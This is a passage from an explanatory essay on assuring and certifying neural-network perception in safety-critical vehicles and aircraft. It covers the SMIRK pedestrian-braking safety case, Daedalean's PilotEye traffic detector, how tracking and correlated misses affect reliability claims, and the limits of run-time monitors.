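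The AI Act uses size in a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it lists the number of parameters among the criteria for designating other models. Size serves as a rough substitute for rating the harm of a failure in advance, which nobody can do for a model with no single stated use. The substitute is unnecessary for an aircraft detector because its use is stated.

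The first issue of ED-324 can cover a network of any depth if its weights are frozen, but it excludes networks that keep adjusting their weights in flight. Depth matters only as a design choice that developers have to record and justify, and through its effects on robustness, running time or explanations.

### Evidence about the process and about the network

A long-standing objection to rules of this kind is that following a good process does not make the product safe. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report for the US National Research Council, Daniel Jackson and colleagues argued that developers of critical software should state their claims about the finished system and support them with direct evidence. Kurd and Kelly wanted analysis of the network itself for similar reasons.

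The objection is stronger for trained networks than for conventional software. Two teams could follow the same plan with the same data, differ only in the random starting weights, and produce one network that misses 1 runway in 10,000 and another that misses 1 in 1,000. Their records of data collection, design and training would be identical except for those weights, so an assessor who read only the records could not tell which network was better. With conventional software, a reviewer can at least compare the code with its requirements.

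Besides those records, the W-shaped process requires engineers to test the selected model and then the installed version. A test of 30,000 independent approaches would very probably distinguish the two networks, with about 3 expected misses for one and 30 for the other. The SAE International and EUROCAE presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted error rates. This emphasizes the product, although EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls ED-324 a "process standard".

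Evidence about the product also depends on the process used to develop it. An assessor cannot tell from a test score whether the test images influenced the network, so they need records of where the images came from and who had access to them. For a trained network, such records are most useful when they help the assessor interpret test results.

If a function needs a failure rate of one in a billion hours, careful records of data and training cannot make up for too few hours of testing. Neither DO-178C nor learning assurance has a proven formula for converting good practice into a failure rate. Decades of service experience support the belief that the process for conventional software works, but trained networks have little comparable experience in critical aircraft functions. This is a good reason to begin with functions whose failure the aircraft and crew can withstand.

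## Two attempts to make the case for a deep detector, 2021 to 2026

Standards and draft rules leave developers to write the safety argument for a particular detector, and few companies publish theirs. The developers of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system from Sweden, did release the software, the images and the whole safety case for its learned component. PilotEye, a commercial product from Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne, detects other aircraft. Much of the reasoning behind it appears in Daedalean's work with EASA.

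### An emergency brake for a simulated road

As Borg, Henriksson and colleagues explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. It works in five steps:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary software calculates how soon the car would hit them. If the time is below 4 seconds, the software requests the latest camera image.
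2. A detector, YOLOv5s, looks for a pedestrian in that image. It has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters.
3. A monitor rejects the detection if that part of the image differs too much from the training data.
4. A few simple rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

The developers deliberately kept the operational design domain narrow. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. People sitting or lying on the road are outside the domain.

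The developers identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract the braking.

The safety case for SMIRK follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). In its six stages, engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the network must help to meet, turn these into measurable requirements for the network, derive data requirements from them, train the network, test it on data that had no influence on the training, and check it inside the complete system. Each stage ends with a written argument that cites specific evidence. The SMIRK case consists of 34 documents, data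 sets and results.

AMLAS allows both tests and formal proofs as evidence about the trained network. Borg and colleagues chose tests because they considered proof methods less mature for a network as complex as YOLOv5. Engineers who had not helped develop the network led the final tests.

All the images came from the simulator. Eight simulated people each moved along 616 scripted paths. Five plain shapes, including a cone, a cylinder, a cube and a pyramid, also crossed the road as objects that should not trigger the brake. The developers trained the detector on three of the people and the cylinder. They reserved a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, the cube and the pyramid for the final tests.

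### What the monitor gains and costs

The monitor is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image to 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error serves as a warning. The developers first gave it the whole camera image, but the background obscured the differences between people and plain shapes, so they then gave it only the contents of the detected box.

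| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

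The first row understates how well the detector did, because some of the images contain no pedestrian. The detector found 99.9 per cent of the pedestrians within 80 metres by itself and 98.0 per cent with the monitor.

Without the monitor, SMIRK produces too many false detections, about half of them pyramids. The monitor rejected all the plain shapes, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The added misses matter for the last requirement in the table, which allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of the sequences, although Borg and colleagues tested it against a limit of 3 per cent. Neither version meets the requirements as written, because the detector alone makes too many false detections and the detector with its monitor has too many repeated misses.

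The road worker accounts for about 92 per cent of the additional misses. The three figures followed the same paths, so each probably appears equally often within 50 metres. If so, SMIRK with its monitor missed the worker in about 9 per cent of the images at that range, which is above the 7 per cent limit for all pedestrians. Borg and colleagues checked children separately because they considered them the hardest group, and found that SMIRK met the requirements for them. The monitor probably rejected the worker because nobody in the training images wore work clothes.

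SMIRK also ignores an object for the rest of an encounter once the monitor has rejected it. This prevents the car from braking for a cone that looks human in one image out of ten, but a single wrong rejection can also prevent it from braking for a real person.

Borg and colleagues then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop in time. SMIRK also passed a second round with slightly altered speeds and distances. Even if these 50 runs were a random sample of real encounters, 50 correct reactions would support only the claim that the miss rate is at most about 6 per cent.

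### What the simulator leaves out

Every performance figure for SMIRK describes how it performs in the simulator. The final test set has 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they come from 1,848 scripted walks by three simulated people. The labels are exact because they come from the positions where the simulator drew each person, whereas people labelling real images make mistakes.

The simulation also makes false detections look rarer than they would be on a road. Scenes contained only scripted objects, so the detector never had to tell a pedestrian from a dog or a signpost. The developers gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every plain shape a simple spherical signature, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, they ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

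The requirements, data separation and independent testing do not depend on the simulator in this way. Borg and colleagues expect their requirements to carry over to real vehicles, and the work on data and deployment to change the most.

### PilotEye and its approval

In July 2021, Avidyne and Daedalean announced PilotEye for existing small aircraft and new types such as electric air taxis, according to AIN's *Avidyne Teams with Daedalean To Offer AI-based Pilot Eye Vision System* (2021). They intended it to help pilots spot traffic, other airborne hazards and possible emergency landing sites, according to AVweb's *Avidyne, Daedalean To Develop AI-Based Avionics Vision Systems*.

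A Daedalean roadmap dates the application for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, to December 2021. In April 2022 the FAA and EASA each issued a document on how they would handle the application. Daedalean expected approval of traffic detection at level C in 2023 and planned to reach level B in 2024 for a system that would control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing.

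PilotEye does not appear to have received the approval planned for 2023. As of early October 2026, neither the authorities nor the companies are known to have announced one, so its certification status is uncertain. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) still included it in September among three AI products for small aircraft.

The second EASA and Daedalean report, by Cima and colleagues, uses Daedalean's traffic detection as its main example. It covers two uses of the system, one where it only informs a pilot and one where it sends its output to a fully autonomous flight computer. Both uses are limited to daytime flight in good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground.

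The report includes a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways a function can fail and rate the effect of each. For example, a traffic display might fail to show an aircraft, show one that does not exist, or show a real one in the wrong place. A pilot looking out of the window may still see an aircraft missing from the display. Showing a false aircraft may make the pilot turn unnecessarily, and showing a real one in the wrong place may make the pilot turn towards it. In an autonomous aircraft, a missed detection by the same network could lead directly to a collision, so the network needs a higher assurance level.

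### From single images to tracks

A 12-megapixel camera in the aircraft's nose takes the images for traffic detection. Ordinary software cuts each image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, and covering the whole image takes at least 54 tiles. The network looks for aeroplanes, helicopters and drones in each tile. Its weights do not change in flight, and it does not use earlier images.

A tracking program then connects detections over time:

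1. It subtracts the aircraft's own movement, so that a turn does not make a stationary object appear to move.
2. It starts a tentative track for each new detection, but does not report it yet.
3. If further detections match the track, the program confirms it and reports it to the pilot or flight computer, with an estimated position and time to collision.
4. If the network misses the object in some images, the program extrapolates its movement and marks the result as extrapolated.
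5. If no more detections match, the program deletes the track.

Daedalean could have trained another network to do this, but ordinary software makes the safety analysis easier. Confirming a track takes time, however. If the network analyses one image per second and the program requires three detections, the third comes two seconds after the first. In that time, two small aircraft flying straight at each other, each at 50 metres per second, get 200 metres closer.

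### Ten misses in a row

Tracking can make a mediocre detector look extremely reliable on paper. If a network misses an aircraft in 5 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

At the other extreme, the network may miss the same 5 per cent of aircraft in every image and always detect the rest. The probability of missing an aircraft ten times in a row is then still 5 per cent, so tracking does not reduce it.

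A small group of difficult cases is enough to spoil the calculation. Suppose 1 aircraft in 1,000 is a white glider in front of a bright cloud, and the network misses it in 95 per cent of images. It misses all other aircraft in 4.9 per cent, independently from one image to the next. The overall miss rate is still 5 per cent, but the probability of ten misses in a row for a randomly chosen aircraft is now about

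$$0.001 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.0006$$

or 6 in 10,000. That is about six billion times the figure for independent misses, and almost all of it comes from the gliders.

In SMIRK's results, misses clustered. Without its monitor, the detector missed about 0.14 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 0.002 per cent of the five-image sequences would contain two or more misses. The measured share was 0.13 per cent, about 70 times as high, even though the simulator lacked most of the variation that makes some real pedestrians harder to see than others.

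Cima and colleagues warn that most methods for filtering or combining sensor data assume that the errors average out to zero. Learning assurance limits only the average size of a network's errors, so a network can satisfy the limit and still make the same mistake on every input of a certain kind. They recommend correcting the training data or, if that is impossible, identifying the affected conditions and handling them separately. An engineer who wants to claim a benefit from tracking should also measure how often the system misses a whole encounter.

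### Other sensors and the person who decides

Both systems combine the camera with another sensor, but in opposite ways. SMIRK uses the camera only after the radar has detected an object, and brakes only if the camera confirms the detection. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the radar misses 2 per cent of pedestrians and the camera independently misses 5 per cent, the system misses about 6.9 per cent.

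PilotEye's camera supplements equipment that picks up signals from other aircraft. The pilot receives a warning if either one detects an aircraft, so with the same two miss rates and independent misses, both would miss only 0.1 per cent of aircraft. But the other equipment cannot detect an aircraft that sends no signal, which leaves the camera as the only sensor for such aircraft. Finding them is the main reason to install it.

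In the advisory version, the pilot still makes the decision, as clinicians did with the small networks of the 1990s. A clinician could go back over a sleep recording, but pilots whose aircraft are 2 kilometres apart and closing at 100 metres per second have only 20 seconds. The display can show a small picture of each detected aircraft, which helps the pilot check a warning, but it cannot show an aircraft that the network missed. The advisory role therefore protects against false warnings better than against missing ones, and against missing ones only if pilots keep looking out as carefully as they did without the system. Even then, the pilot and the camera may both miss a white glider in front of a cloud.

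SMIRK depends less on a person. It decides to brake by itself, and the driver is expected to act when it does not, including when the monitor rejects a detection. The developers rated a missed pedestrian as easy to control because the driver can brake. That argument is weakest when the driver is looking away, which is also when an emergency brake is most useful.

### Certifying the system or the network

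According to Cima and colleagues, safety is a property of the entire system in its operating conditions, not of any single sensor, monitor or controller. SMIRK's results support this. The detector recognised the pedestrian immediately in both of its collisions, so a perfect network would not have prevented them. Most of the false detections that remained after the monitor were real children far away whose boxes overlapped too little with the correct ones. The test counted these as errors, although braking would have been the right response.

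On this view, an authority should judge how often the whole car or aircraft ends up in danger. It could then accept a mediocre network if narrow operating conditions, other sensors, tracking and an attentive person make up for its errors.

The difficulty is noticing the errors. As in run-time assurance generally, a simple monitor can do this only if it has another way to measure the danger. In an example from Cima and colleagues, a network steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline, and a monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far. To catch overlooked aircraft that send no signal, a monitor would itself have to recognise aircraft in images, and engineers would then need a safety argument for the monitor's perception. SMIRK's monitor examines only what the detector has already reported, so it does not look for missed objects.

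Cima and colleagues add that the fallback may be as hard to design as the monitor. Stopping is reasonable for a taxiing aircraft, but not always on a motorway or an active runway, and switching between controllers can create new hazards. Even a perfect monitor would only detect that the network had failed, and could not perform the network's task.

They conclude that if a monitor has to become this complex, engineers would probably get a more reliable system by improving the monitored component instead. They would confine the network to single images, leave everything else to conventional software, and assign a high assurance level jointly to the network, its tracker and its check for unfamiliar images. Adding a monitor to limit the damage would not lower that level. An authority that certifies the whole system may therefore still need good evidence about the network, especially about how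 well it detects pedestrians or aircraft that nothing else on board can detect.
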